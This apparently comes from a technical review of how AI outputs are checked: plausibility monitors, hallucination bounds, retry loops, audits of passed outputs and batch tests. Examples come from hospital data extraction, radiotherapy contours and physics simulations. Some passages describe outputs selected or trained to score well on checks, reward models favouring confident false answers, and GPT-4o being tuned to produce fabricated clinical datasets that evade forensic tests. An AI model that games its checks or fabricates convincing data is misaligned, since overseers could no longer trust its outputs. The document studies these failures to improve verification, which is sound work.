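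For programs written by the coding agent Codex, this monitor missed 5% of failures in the games Seaquest and 18% in Kangaroo, and none in the capacity task. It missed 61% in the report-writing task, because the changes affected formats, identities and nested data that it did not record. Codex could write checks that covered these changes. After the researchers told it that only its checks would call it back, the checks in its new programs missed none of the failures in this task.

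The monitor also often failed to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. It raised false alarms on at most 3% of unchanged runs in the games and the capacity task, but on 52% to 69% of programs that still worked after a change. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when successes fell below half the usual number, missed 7% to 9% of failures and raised false alarms on at most 11% of working programs. If a developer can observe whether the task succeeded, counting successes is a better use of effort than building a more elaborate reference distribution.

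### Why language models write plausible falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, divides a set of plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E, so every error in E is plausible by definition. The paper analyzes how often a language model will generate one of these errors after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

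They answer it by turning the model into a plausibility check. The check accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. It then faces an equal mixture of valid strings from the training distribution and errors chosen at random. Their result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of the mixture that the check gets wrong, so twice that rate equals the check's false-alarm rate plus its missed-error rate. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often real training text exceeds the threshold with how often the model's own text does.

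The proof has two parts. First, the model gives every error that passes the check a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors that pass is no greater than the probability that the model generates one of them. Second, the share of valid training text that the check rejects exceeds the probability that the model generates something below the threshold by at most δ. Anything below the threshold is either an error or a valid string. The valid strings below the threshold have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

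If a birthday never appears in the training data, the model cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The misclassification rate is then close to one half, and a calibrated model that gives a date will almost always be wrong. A check with a register of births, which the model lacks, could separate right dates from wrong ones perfectly, whereas right and wrong outputs look the same to the check in the case of the copied potassium values.

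According to the theory, the error rate on facts without any pattern should be at least the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, minus some corrections. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one would be new.

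The corrections matter for small training sets. With a million training examples, they reduce the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to about 8%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 100 million, the minimum is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm can come close to this lower bound, so the bound is nearly exact in this setting.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) contrasts one-off details with recurring regularities such as grammar, which models can learn without error. This explains why a false statement usually reads well. For example, a model is trained on thousands of sentences about birthdays but perhaps only one about a particular person's birthday.

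The theory makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the training data contain no errors, and the birthday result also assumes that each fact has only one wording and that the right answers are random and unrelated to each other. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the data or several wordings would make the model err more, so the lower bound is conservative in those two respects. But real facts often have patterns, and a model that can infer an answer it has never read may make fewer errors than the bound for random facts allows.

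Calibration is the weakest point. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the pretrained models it tested were well calibrated, but that later training could break this. When δ is large, the right-hand side of the inequality can fall below zero, and the bound then allows any error rate. So the bound applies best to pretrained models, which few people use directly. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and point out that a program that has a fixed list of answers and otherwise returns "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

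"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a different reason why the errors survive later training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, answering raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 90% chance of being right.

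The theory grew out of Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), whose assumptions *Innovation* (2026) examines. Without an extra assumption about how regular the probabilities are, the earlier bound gives no useful limit once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts. The simulations are more favourable to the theory. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns found that changing the amount of novelty in the training data changed the error rate as the theory predicts.

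*Paper Close Reading: Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a LessWrong post, raises objections to the paper's abstract and introduction. The paper's definition of hallucination leaves out reasoning mistakes, such as a wrong sign in algebra, which need not involve a missing fact. The post's author also repeated the paper's opening test, which asks for Kalai's birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 answered that they did not know, while a DeepSeek model invented a date three times in a row. The author asks why, if benchmarks reward guessing, the leading models hallucinate less while their benchmark scores keep rising. One question about one person is thin evidence, but the objection is fair and suggests that developers can train models to abstain without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

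### Outputs selected or trained to score well

The same post describes how later training can also produce plausible falsehoods. In this training, people or reward models (networks trained to imitate people's ratings) grade a model's answers. Graders who don't know the right answer may prefer a convincing false one to an admission of ignorance, and the training then reinforces the false one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work showing that reward models also often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

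Selecting the most plausible of several outputs has a similar effect without any training. For the patient whose potassium is 5.8, the AI system might write 5.8 in 80% of attempts and 4.3 in the rest. If the hospital accepts the first attempt, the error rate for this patient is 20%. If the software makes ten attempts and keeps the one nearest the reference mean, it returns 4.3 whenever that value appears at least once, which happens 89% of the time. Rewarding the model for its plausibility score during training would push its outputs toward the reference mean for every unusual patient.

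A check is therefore more informative if it played no part in producing the output. *PMO-Dock* (2026) used PoseBusters to test 1,335 computer-generated molecules that had the highest docking scores. Of these, 55.7% passed, compared with 77.3% of 308 known molecules docked with the same software. Some of the generated molecules probably scored well because of weaknesses in the docking score, though they may also differ from the known ones in other ways. PoseBusters could reveal the difference because the molecules had not been selected to pass it. If chemists also used PoseBusters to select molecules, they would need another test to check the results.

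Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, studied what happens when someone uses the results of a check to improve fabricated data. They had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional clinical studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. They then ran forensic tests on patients' details, last digits, correlations, outliers and distribution shapes.

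Of 304 tests, 103 (33.9%) detected signs of fabrication. Some patients had names inconsistent with their gender, first visits fell on weekends, and ages did not match dates. Variables that should have been related had correlations below 0.1.

The researchers used these findings to build a customised version of GPT-4o, which produced 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) flagged a problem. If each test flags 5% of genuine datasets, about 15 flags in 304 tests would be normal, so the refined data as a group may have looked no worse than real data. Four of the datasets passed as authentic, but the other eight still had suspicious distributions or other faults.

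The result shows that the tests lost much of their power once the data's maker knew them. It doesn't show that the data would pass unfamiliar tests, since the researchers checked the second group for the same kinds of fault they had tried to remove. In a related example of honest use, *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* reports that GPT-4o's invented surgical data closely matched a real dataset when the researchers gave the model that dataset's summary statistics. A fabricator can therefore also use a reference distribution as a guide to what a fake dataset should look like. To establish that a trial took place, an investigator has to look outside the dataset, for example at consent forms and the clinic's appointment records.

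### Retrying until the check passes

Many developers connect a check to an automatic retry. If an output fails, the software requests another from the AI system until one passes. This seems safe because no failed output reaches the user.

Suppose 20% of outputs are wrong, and the check passes 99% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 79.2% chance of being correct and passing, and an 8% chance of being wrong and passing. Of the outputs that the software accepts,

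0.08 / (0.792 + 0.08) = 9.2%

are wrong. The check has more than halved the error rate, but further retries can't lower it, since every accepted output had to pass the same imperfect test.

The retries also remove the flags. Without retries, 1,000 cases would produce 128 flags, 120 of them for real errors, and a reviewer who corrected those errors would leave 80 wrong outputs. With unlimited retries, the hospital gets 1,000 accepted outputs, of which 92 are wrong and none are flagged.

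This calculation assumes that every retry has the same 20% chance of error. Often, though, something about the case causes the error, such as an illegible note or a fact missing from the training data, and the AI system gets that case wrong every time. Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors tended to recur when they changed the setting of a question. If the wrong answers vary enough that each has a separate 40% chance of passing, every such case eventually passes with a wrong answer. The table compares the two situations for 1,000 cases.

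| Attempts allowed | Wrong outputs accepted, same chance of error each time | Flags left | Wrong outputs accepted, same cases always wrong | Flags left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 128 | 80 | 128 |
| 3 | 92 | 2 | 157 | 43 |
| 5 | 92 | 0 | 184 | 16 |
| 10 | 92 | 0 | 199 | 1 |

In the second situation, ten attempts bring the error rate back to almost 20%, about what it would be if the hospital had no check. Most systems probably fall between the two situations.

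Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in programming, where a model can generate solutions until one passes a set of tests. Tests with limited coverage accept some wrong programs, which caps accuracy regardless of the number of attempts. When they counted the harm from wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They also found that weaker models can't match a sufficiently strong one by retrying. The arithmetic above is consistent with this, since with 50% wrong outputs the same check would leave 29% wrong after retries instead of 9.2%.

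*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that repeated attempts produce correct solutions to problems that a model rarely solves, but the benefit depends on a verifier that can pick out those solutions. A plausibility check is a poor verifier when the correct answer is unusual. For the patient with a potassium level of 5.8, the check rejects the correct value every time. The software retries until the AI system wrongly writes 4.3, which takes five attempts on average, so a 20% chance of error becomes a certainty.

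A hospital can avoid most of this by sending a case to a person after the first or second failure and by storing every rejected attempt. Here, the stored attempts would show 5.8 several times in a row before the 4.3, which is a good reason to open the note.

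## Estimating missed errors and comparing whole batches

A hospital that reviews only the outputs a check flags can't tell how many errors the check missed. Suppose the check flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 200 of the 500 are wrong. The check may have caught every error, if the other 9,500 outputs are all correct, or only about 2% of the errors, if they are all wrong.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this observation in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. They study filters that select documents for people to read, such as evidence in a lawsuit, where any relevant document the filter leaves out is lost. A method that examines only the selected documents can't guarantee an upper limit on these losses below the size of the whole unselected pool, if the limit must hold whatever the unselected documents contain. Labelling more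 of the selected documents doesn't lower that limit.

A change in the number of flags is just as ambiguous. If an update to the AI system reduces the flags from 500 to 300, the system may be making fewer errors, or its errors may look more like correct outputs. A developer can find out which by planting errors and counting how many the check flags, or by inspecting a sample of the outputs that passed.

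### Seeded errors

Seeded errors take little work to test because the developer knows where each one is. In the Mayo Clinic test, the best version of the check found 33 of 37 seeded errors, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 75% to 96%. Narrowing that interval to five percentage points either way would take about 150 seeded errors, and narrowing it to three would take more than 400.

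The interval accounts only for chance in sampling 37 errors of that kind, not for the choice of errors, which can matter as much. Of the 227 errors that the physicist made for tuning and testing, 99 changed an organ's volume, 74 moved its boundary, 40 put it in the wrong place and 14 were stray or jagged slices. The autoencoder version caught 97% of the misplaced contours in the tuning set but only 81% of the volume errors. If four in five real errors were misplaced contours and the rest were volume errors, its sensitivity would be about 94%. If four in five were volume errors and the rest were boundary errors, it would be about 82%. Few clinics know their own mix of errors, but those that do can weight the results accordingly.

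Real errors may also differ from seeded ones in ways that no weighting can correct. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests a detector on mathematical models that language models wrote, found that many real outputs contained several overlapping mistakes that varied widely in severity. A seeded error is usually one clean change. Several mistakes together may be easier to flag than one, so a seeded test can underestimate sensitivity as well as overestimate it. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites a 2023 argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from those that machine translation systems make.

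*Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for detecting false statements by language models, describes a compromise in which the developer withholds the information needed to answer a question and collects the errors the model then makes. The model produces these errors itself, but the developer chose the conditions that caused them. *Mycelium* warns that good results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones.

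Collecting natural errors takes much more work. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews from an AI conference with the papers under review and found only 20 false statements by reviewers, a rate of about 1.7%. If a hypothetical detector caught 15 of those 20, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 53% to 89%. This estimate would be less precise than one based on the Mayo Clinic's 37 seeded errors, but it would measure how well the detector catches real errors.

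Brooks and colleagues concede that their fabricated errors could be seen as a weakness, and they plan to improve the check with real errors that it detects in use. Those errors will be useful for tuning, but they can't be used to measure sensitivity, because a collection of errors that the check flagged contains none that it missed. The check would appear to catch 100%. The test collection also needs errors found in other ways, such as through complaints or audits.

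### Auditing the outputs that passed

Suppose the hospital draws 300 of the 9,500 passed outputs at random, compares each with the doctor's note, and finds three errors. Then

missed errors ≈ 9,500 × 3/300 = 95

sensitivity ≈ 200 / (200 + 95) = 68%

The estimate is rough because it is based on only three observed errors. The 95% interval for the error rate among passed outputs is 0.2% to 2.9%, so the check may have missed between 20 and 275 errors. The table shows how the interval for sensitivity narrows if larger samples have the same error rate.

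| Passed outputs inspected | Errors found | Missed errors, 95% interval | Sensitivity, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 20 to 275 | 42% to 91% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 46 to 174 | 53% to 81% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 64 to 135 | 60% to 76% |

The last interval is somewhat too wide, because the calculation ignores the fact that the sample covers almost a third of the passed outputs.

A sample without errors does not prove that the check missed none. In that case, the upper limit on the error rate is

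limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

where n is the number of outputs inspected and α is the accepted chance that the true rate lies above the limit. With 300 outputs and α at 5%, the limit is 1.0%, so the check could still have missed 94 errors. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that reporting only the best estimate rewards small samples, since they are less likely to contain an awkward error.

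In Webber's example, a document search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant ones among the 100,000 it doesn't return, so it finds 25% of the relevant material. If an auditor inspects 100 documents from each pool, the estimate averages 31% over repeated audits. In about one audit in twenty, the sample from the larger pool contains nothing relevant, and the estimate is 100%. Webber also found that the usual confidence intervals based on a bell curve are unreliable here, and recommends a method that models the number of relevant documents in each pool separately.

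Another common mistake is to quote the margin of error for the wrong quantity. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of claims about legal search software, explains that "±2% at 95% confidence" often means only that someone drew 2,400 documents at random. If the 10,000 hospital outputs contained 295 errors, a random sample of 2,400 would include about 71 of them. The margin of error for sensitivity depends on those 71, so it would be about ten percentage points either way.

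To show that its check catches at least 90% of errors, a hospital has to rule out the possibility that the check missed more than 22. That means inspecting roughly 1,200 passed outputs and finding none wrong. Even if only ten errors had got through, the hospital would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding none in a sample that large. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no audit design can do much better. The number of inspections needed to rule out m missed errors among N passed outputs grows in proportion to N/m, even if the auditor can choose each output after seeing the previous one and inspections of flagged outputs don't count toward the total.

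The auditor can make the estimate somewhat more precise by sampling more heavily where errors are common. Suppose 65 of the 95 missed errors are among the 1,000 passed outputs that scored closest to the threshold. If the auditor takes 100 of the 300 samples from that group and 200 from the rest, the estimate is typically off by about 43 missed errors instead of 55. The gain is modest because the rest is a large pool in which errors are rare. The auditor still has to sample that pool, because most potassium values copied from the wrong patient score as well as correct ones.

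All of this assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If reviewers overlook half of the errors, the three they found represent six, and the sensitivity is about 51% instead of 68%. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct outputs, all three outputs they marked as errors may be correct. Getting a second opinion on those three takes very little work, but looking for overlooked errors means rereading the other 297. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a limited correction for when the auditor knows the minimum share of errors that reviewers find.

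If the hospital changes the threshold in response to the three errors, it needs a new sample to test the new threshold. The new threshold would look better on the old sample than it really is, because the hospital chose it to catch those errors.

An audit can also reveal why errors occur. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) describes an audit that compared extracted health-record data with the original records in waves, using the first results to decide which patients to check next. The auditors discovered that the extraction program was written on the assumption that every visit included vital signs. They also found supporting information for 23 of 52 patients whose records lacked a test for homocysteine, a substance in the blood. Plausibility scores for the extracted values would not have shown this, because missing values can't be scored.

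### A chest-scan study with no estimate of missed errors

Published tests often review only the flagged outputs. Varghese, Stam and colleagues at the Netherlands Cancer Institute describe one such test in *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the annual congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology. They wanted to study how radiation dose affects patients with lung cancer, which requires accurate contours for more patients than people can check by hand. Two AI programs outlined 33 chest structures on 1,441 CT scans. The researchers used 1,000 scans to develop the check and 441 to test it.

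They started with 17 measurements of shape and size and removed those that were closely correlated or useful for too few structures. Six remained: the three dimensions of the box around the structure, elongation, surface-to-volume ratio, and sphericity. The check flagged contours with a Mahalanobis distance above 5, or above 7 for bones and the body outline. It also flagged structures in several pieces, except those that naturally have separate parts, such as the rib cage.

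In the test scans, the ESTRO study's check flagged a median of 1.8% of contours per structure. The researchers reviewed the flagged contours and judged a median of 39.8% per structure to be real errors. The rest showed unusual anatomy or organs cut off by the edge of the scan. The share of real errors was below 19% for a quarter of the structures and above 72% for another quarter.

For a typical structure, these figures imply about eight flags in 441 scans, three of them for real errors. If 1% of the contours that passed were also wrong, the check missed about four errors and had a sensitivity of about 40%. If 5% were wrong, it missed about 22 and had a sensitivity of about 13%. Either is possible, and the researchers left the false-negative rate to further research. They accept more false alarms to minimise undetected errors, but without that rate they can't tell how much this reduces the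 number of undetected errors.

The reference adds to the doubt because it consists of the AI programs' own contours from the 1,000 development scans, and the abstract mentions automatic clean-up of these but no manual correction. If a program regularly cuts off the same part of an organ, the shortened shape counts as normal and passes. The test scans contain about 14,000 passed contours, and inspecting a random 300 of them would have given a first upper limit on how many errors were missed.

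### Comparing a whole batch with the reference

Comparing a whole batch of outputs with the reference distribution can reveal errors that checking each output separately misses. When every potassium level in the earlier example was 0.2 too low, the check flagged only 0.64% of values, compared with 0.27% when the values were correct. But the average of 100 correct values would vary from batch to batch with a standard deviation of only 0.04. A shift of 0.2 moves that average by five standard deviations, so 100 values are enough to detect it.

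A batch can also be too uniform. The model that estimated potassium from heart tracings gave answers too close to the average. Their standard deviation was 0.28 instead of 0.4, so they almost never triggered a flag. A batch of 100 correct values would usually have a standard deviation between 0.34 and 0.46, so 0.28 would be unusually low.

Statisticians call this kind of comparison a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that the batch and the reference come from the same distribution. The software calculates a statistic that grows as the two samples differ more, such as the gap between their averages. It then recalculates the statistic for batches drawn from the reference to see how large it gets by chance. The rank of the batch's statistic among these repeats gives a p-value, just as the rank of one output's score among the calibration scores gives a conformal p-value.

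A low p-value means that the batch differs from the reference, but the AI system may not have caused the difference. For example, potassium levels will also be higher if a hospital starts admitting more kidney patients.

A classifier can look for many kinds of difference at once, including differences in spread, which comparing averages misses, and unusual combinations of measurements, which comparing each measurement separately misses. The developer labels each case as "reference" or "batch", trains the classifier on half of the cases, and tests it on the other half. If both samples are the same size and come from the same distribution, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so 55% accuracy would be strong evidence of a difference. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) develops this method and notes that two-sample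 tests can evaluate generative models whose likelihoods can't be calculated. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that holding back half the data makes the method unsuitable for small samples.

Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, use a classifier test that does not hold data back. Physicists originally developed it to search collider data for unknown particles. The classifier learns a function f that approximates the logarithm of the batch's density divided by the reference's density. The function is positive where the batch has too many cases and negative where it has too few. The test statistic is

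t = 2 Σ f(x) over the batch − 2 (N_batch / N_ref) Σ (e^f(x) − 1) over the reference

where N_batch and N_ref are the numbers of cases. If the classifier finds no difference, f is zero everywhere and so is t. Because the software evaluates the classifier on its own training data, t tends to be too high. Repeating the whole procedure on batches drawn from the reference shows how high it gets without any real difference.

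The researchers tested FlowSim, a neural network that quickly simulates jets, which are sprays of particles from proton collisions. Each jet has 16 measurements, such as its momentum and mass. The researchers compared batches of FlowSim jets with a million jets from the slower conventional simulation it imitates. The table gives the median Z-score, which expresses the p-value as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

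| FlowSim jets in the batch | Median Z-score | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 16% |
| 20,000 | 1.62 | 5% |
| 50,000 | 3.82 | 0.007% |
| 100,000 | 7.08 | far below 0.001% |
| 200,000 | 11.82 | far below 0.001% |

FlowSim was equally accurate in every row and only the number of jets changed, so a batch that passes the test may be too small to reveal the fault. But a very large batch can fail because of a difference with no practical effect. A p-value should therefore be reported with a measure of the size of the difference, such as the shift in the average potassium level. Cappelli and colleagues use the results to set a limit on how many jets a physicist can generate before the faults begin to show. They estimate that the discrepancy reaches one standard deviation at about 10,000 jets and three at about 40,000.

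The largest Z-scores are extrapolations. The researchers ran 200 repeats for each batch size, too few to measure a probability below about one in 200, so they fitted a standard curve to the repeats and read the p-values from its tail. The curve fits well, but they say they do not yet understand why.

The classifier can also show where the two samples differ, because it gives each case a score. In a simpler experiment with four measurements per case, Cappelli and colleagues looked at the top-scoring 1% of cases from a poorly trained generator and found that it had trouble reproducing extreme values and their correlations. A hospital could send the highest-scoring outputs in a failed batch to a reviewer first.

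### Errors that leave the batch unchanged

If an AI system copies 10,000 potassium levels correctly but attaches every one to the wrong patient, the batch still contains the same 10,000 numbers as the correct records. Its average, spread and every other statistic of the values alone are therefore unchanged. No two-sample test on those values can detect the error, however large the batch.

Errors can also cancel. If a model records 50 smokers as non-smokers and 50 non-smokers as smokers, the total number of smokers is still right. Some errors cancel only partly. If a random half of the potassium levels are 0.2 too high and the rest are 0.2 too low, the average stays the same but the standard deviation rises from 0.40 to about 0.45. A test of averages would miss this, but a test of the whole distribution could detect it in a large enough batch.

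A batch comparison can detect shuffled values if it also includes other data from the same patient, such as yesterday's potassium. When the values are correct, the change in potassium since yesterday has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the values are shuffled, it rises to about 0.57, which is easy to detect with 100 patients. If only 2% of the values belong to the wrong patient, it rises to 0.308, and the hospital would need about 3,000 patients for the difference to reach two standard errors. Even then, the hospital would know only that something was wrong with the batch, and someone would have to check the notes to find the 60 or so wrong values.

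Batch comparisons are also much less useful when someone has adjusted the data to match the reference, as with the fabricated eye-disease datasets that passed forensic tests.

### Flatiron's VALID framework

Flatiron Health's VALID framework, described by Estevez and colleagues, checks individual patients' data as well as whole batches. It compares the extracted data with human readers' work, looks for contradictory or implausible values, and tests whether a study's results can be repeated on the extracted data. According to Flatiron Health (2026), a peer-reviewed journal published the framework in April 2026, and the company applies it to every dataset it makes with language models.

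Ward and colleagues applied the framework to 373,524 patients with prostate cancer. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted facts that are right with the share of true facts that were extracted. The model's F1 score was 2.10% lower than the human readers' for the first diagnosis and its date, 2.11% lower for the cancer's spread and its date, and 0.52% lower for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment.

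The consistency check measured the share of patients who had received more than one course of treatment for cancer that had spread but still responded to hormone treatment. This share was 3.3% higher in the model's data than in the human-extracted data. The survival comparison covered patients whose first treatment for resistant cancer that had spread was a newer type of hormone drug. Their median survival was 25.3 months in the model's data and 24.4 months in the human-extracted data.

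The 95% intervals for those two figures, 24.9 to 25.8 and 23.7 to 25.1 months, barely overlap. If the two groups of patients were independent, the 0.9-month gap would be slightly larger than chance could easily explain, though it may be too small to matter for most research. In a second treatment group, the medians were closer, at 15.8 and 15.9 months, but both intervals were more than three months wide, so this match is weaker evidence than it looks.

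Similar survival also can't show that the individual records are right. If the model recorded a treatment for some patients who never had it, and they lived about as long as the others, median survival would hardly change. The comparison with human readers is the part of the framework that can detect such errors, and it covered at most 500 patients per test.

All the researchers in that study worked for Flatiron, which sells the data and belongs to the Roche pharmaceutical group as an independent affiliate. They chose the variables, the consistency checks and the treatment groups. Peer review of the framework is not a substitute for having an outside team repeat the extraction on the same records.

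*Extending the Validation of Accuracy* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, 2026) compared data extracted for 13,901 British patients with prostate cancer against the national cancer registry. The researchers also work for Flatiron, but Flatiron does not run the registry, so the reference is partly independent. One-year survival for the most advanced stage was 85.4% in the extracted data and 84.3% in the registry. The share of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis was 18.6% in the extracted data and 16.4% in the registry. The model may have recorded too many cancers as having spread, or the hospitals in the dataset may see sicker patients, and we can't tell which from the totals.

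Their plausibility check was better targeted because it tested a relationship between two extracted facts, which random mix-ups between patients would weaken. Surgeons rarely remove the prostate when the cancer has already spread at diagnosis, and the data showed the operation in 0.3% of such patients, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer spread later. If the model had often confused the two groups, the percentages would have been closer together.

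### When nobody can check the source

Zhang and colleagues, who studied delays in diagnosing chronic hives, had no human readers like Flatiron's. They could not compare the extracted symptoms with the charts and had no measure of the software's accuracy, so they relied on consistency and clinical plausibility.

Adding the extracted symptoms increased the number of patients with a recorded symptom from 29,457 to 56,551. The median time from first symptom to diagnosis rose from zero to 624 days, and the average rose from 157 to 570 days. An earlier German model, based on expert opinion and published literature, had estimated the delay at two years. The longer delay therefore looks more plausible, but extraction errors could have produced the same agreement. The search covered only the period before diagnosis, so any unrelated rash or itch it picked up could only move the first symptom earlier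 and lengthen the delay.

Zhang and colleagues recognise this and describe 570 days as an upper estimate. They say that the extracted symptoms made the data more complete, but don't claim that they made it more accurate. They call their comparison with the German model descriptive, not a validation. Flatiron's data has better support because people read some of the same records, even though they worked for Flatiron. If the owner of the hives data let outsiders compare a few hundred extracted symptoms with the notes, the outsiders could estimate how many of the early mentions were about hives.

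### In which order to combine the checks

Plausibility scoring should come first, because it is practical to run on every output and doesn't require knowing the right answer. Outputs that score high still need the next check. In the audit example, 95 errors passed the plausibility check. If software then compares all 9,500 passed outputs with the doctors' notes and catches four in five of those errors, 19 get through. If the hospital compares only the flagged outputs with the notes, all 95 get through. The figure of 19 assumes that the two checks fail on different cases, but an illegible note may cause both to fail.

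The comparison with the source comes second. It catches an ordinary potassium value from the wrong patient, which the plausibility score can't. The score is still needed because the source may be wrong. If a doctor typed 61 instead of 6.1, a faithful copy would match the note, and only the plausibility check would catch the error.

Some outputs have no written source to compare with. A CT scan doesn't mark where the bladder ends, so a clinic can have a second program draw the contour and measure how much the two versions differ. Rhee, Cardenas and colleagues tested this on organs and treatment areas in the female pelvis (*Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system*). The best measure was the agreement between the two surfaces within 1 to 3 mm, which classified contours correctly more than 90% of the time for most structures. Recomputation comes third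 because it requires a second, separately developed system. It can't detect errors that both systems make, and these are more likely if both learned from the same contours. A disagreement also doesn't show which version is wrong.

People should then review the outputs that the earlier checks flagged and a random sample of those that passed them all. Without that sample, the hospital would again have no estimate of the errors the combined checks miss. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* also recommends regular tests on updated benchmark data and a record of how often staff correct the AI, since a change in that rate can reveal a fault in the model or in how people use it.

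Reviewers miss errors too, and a clinic can measure how many by seeding errors into the work they review. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues did this with an automated system for planning radiotherapy in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*. Reviewers detected a high share of the errors at key steps, but none at the step where staff uploaded and approved the contours. Those staff had no training in checking contours. Nealon and colleagues concluded that a radiation oncologist has to review the final contours and doses.
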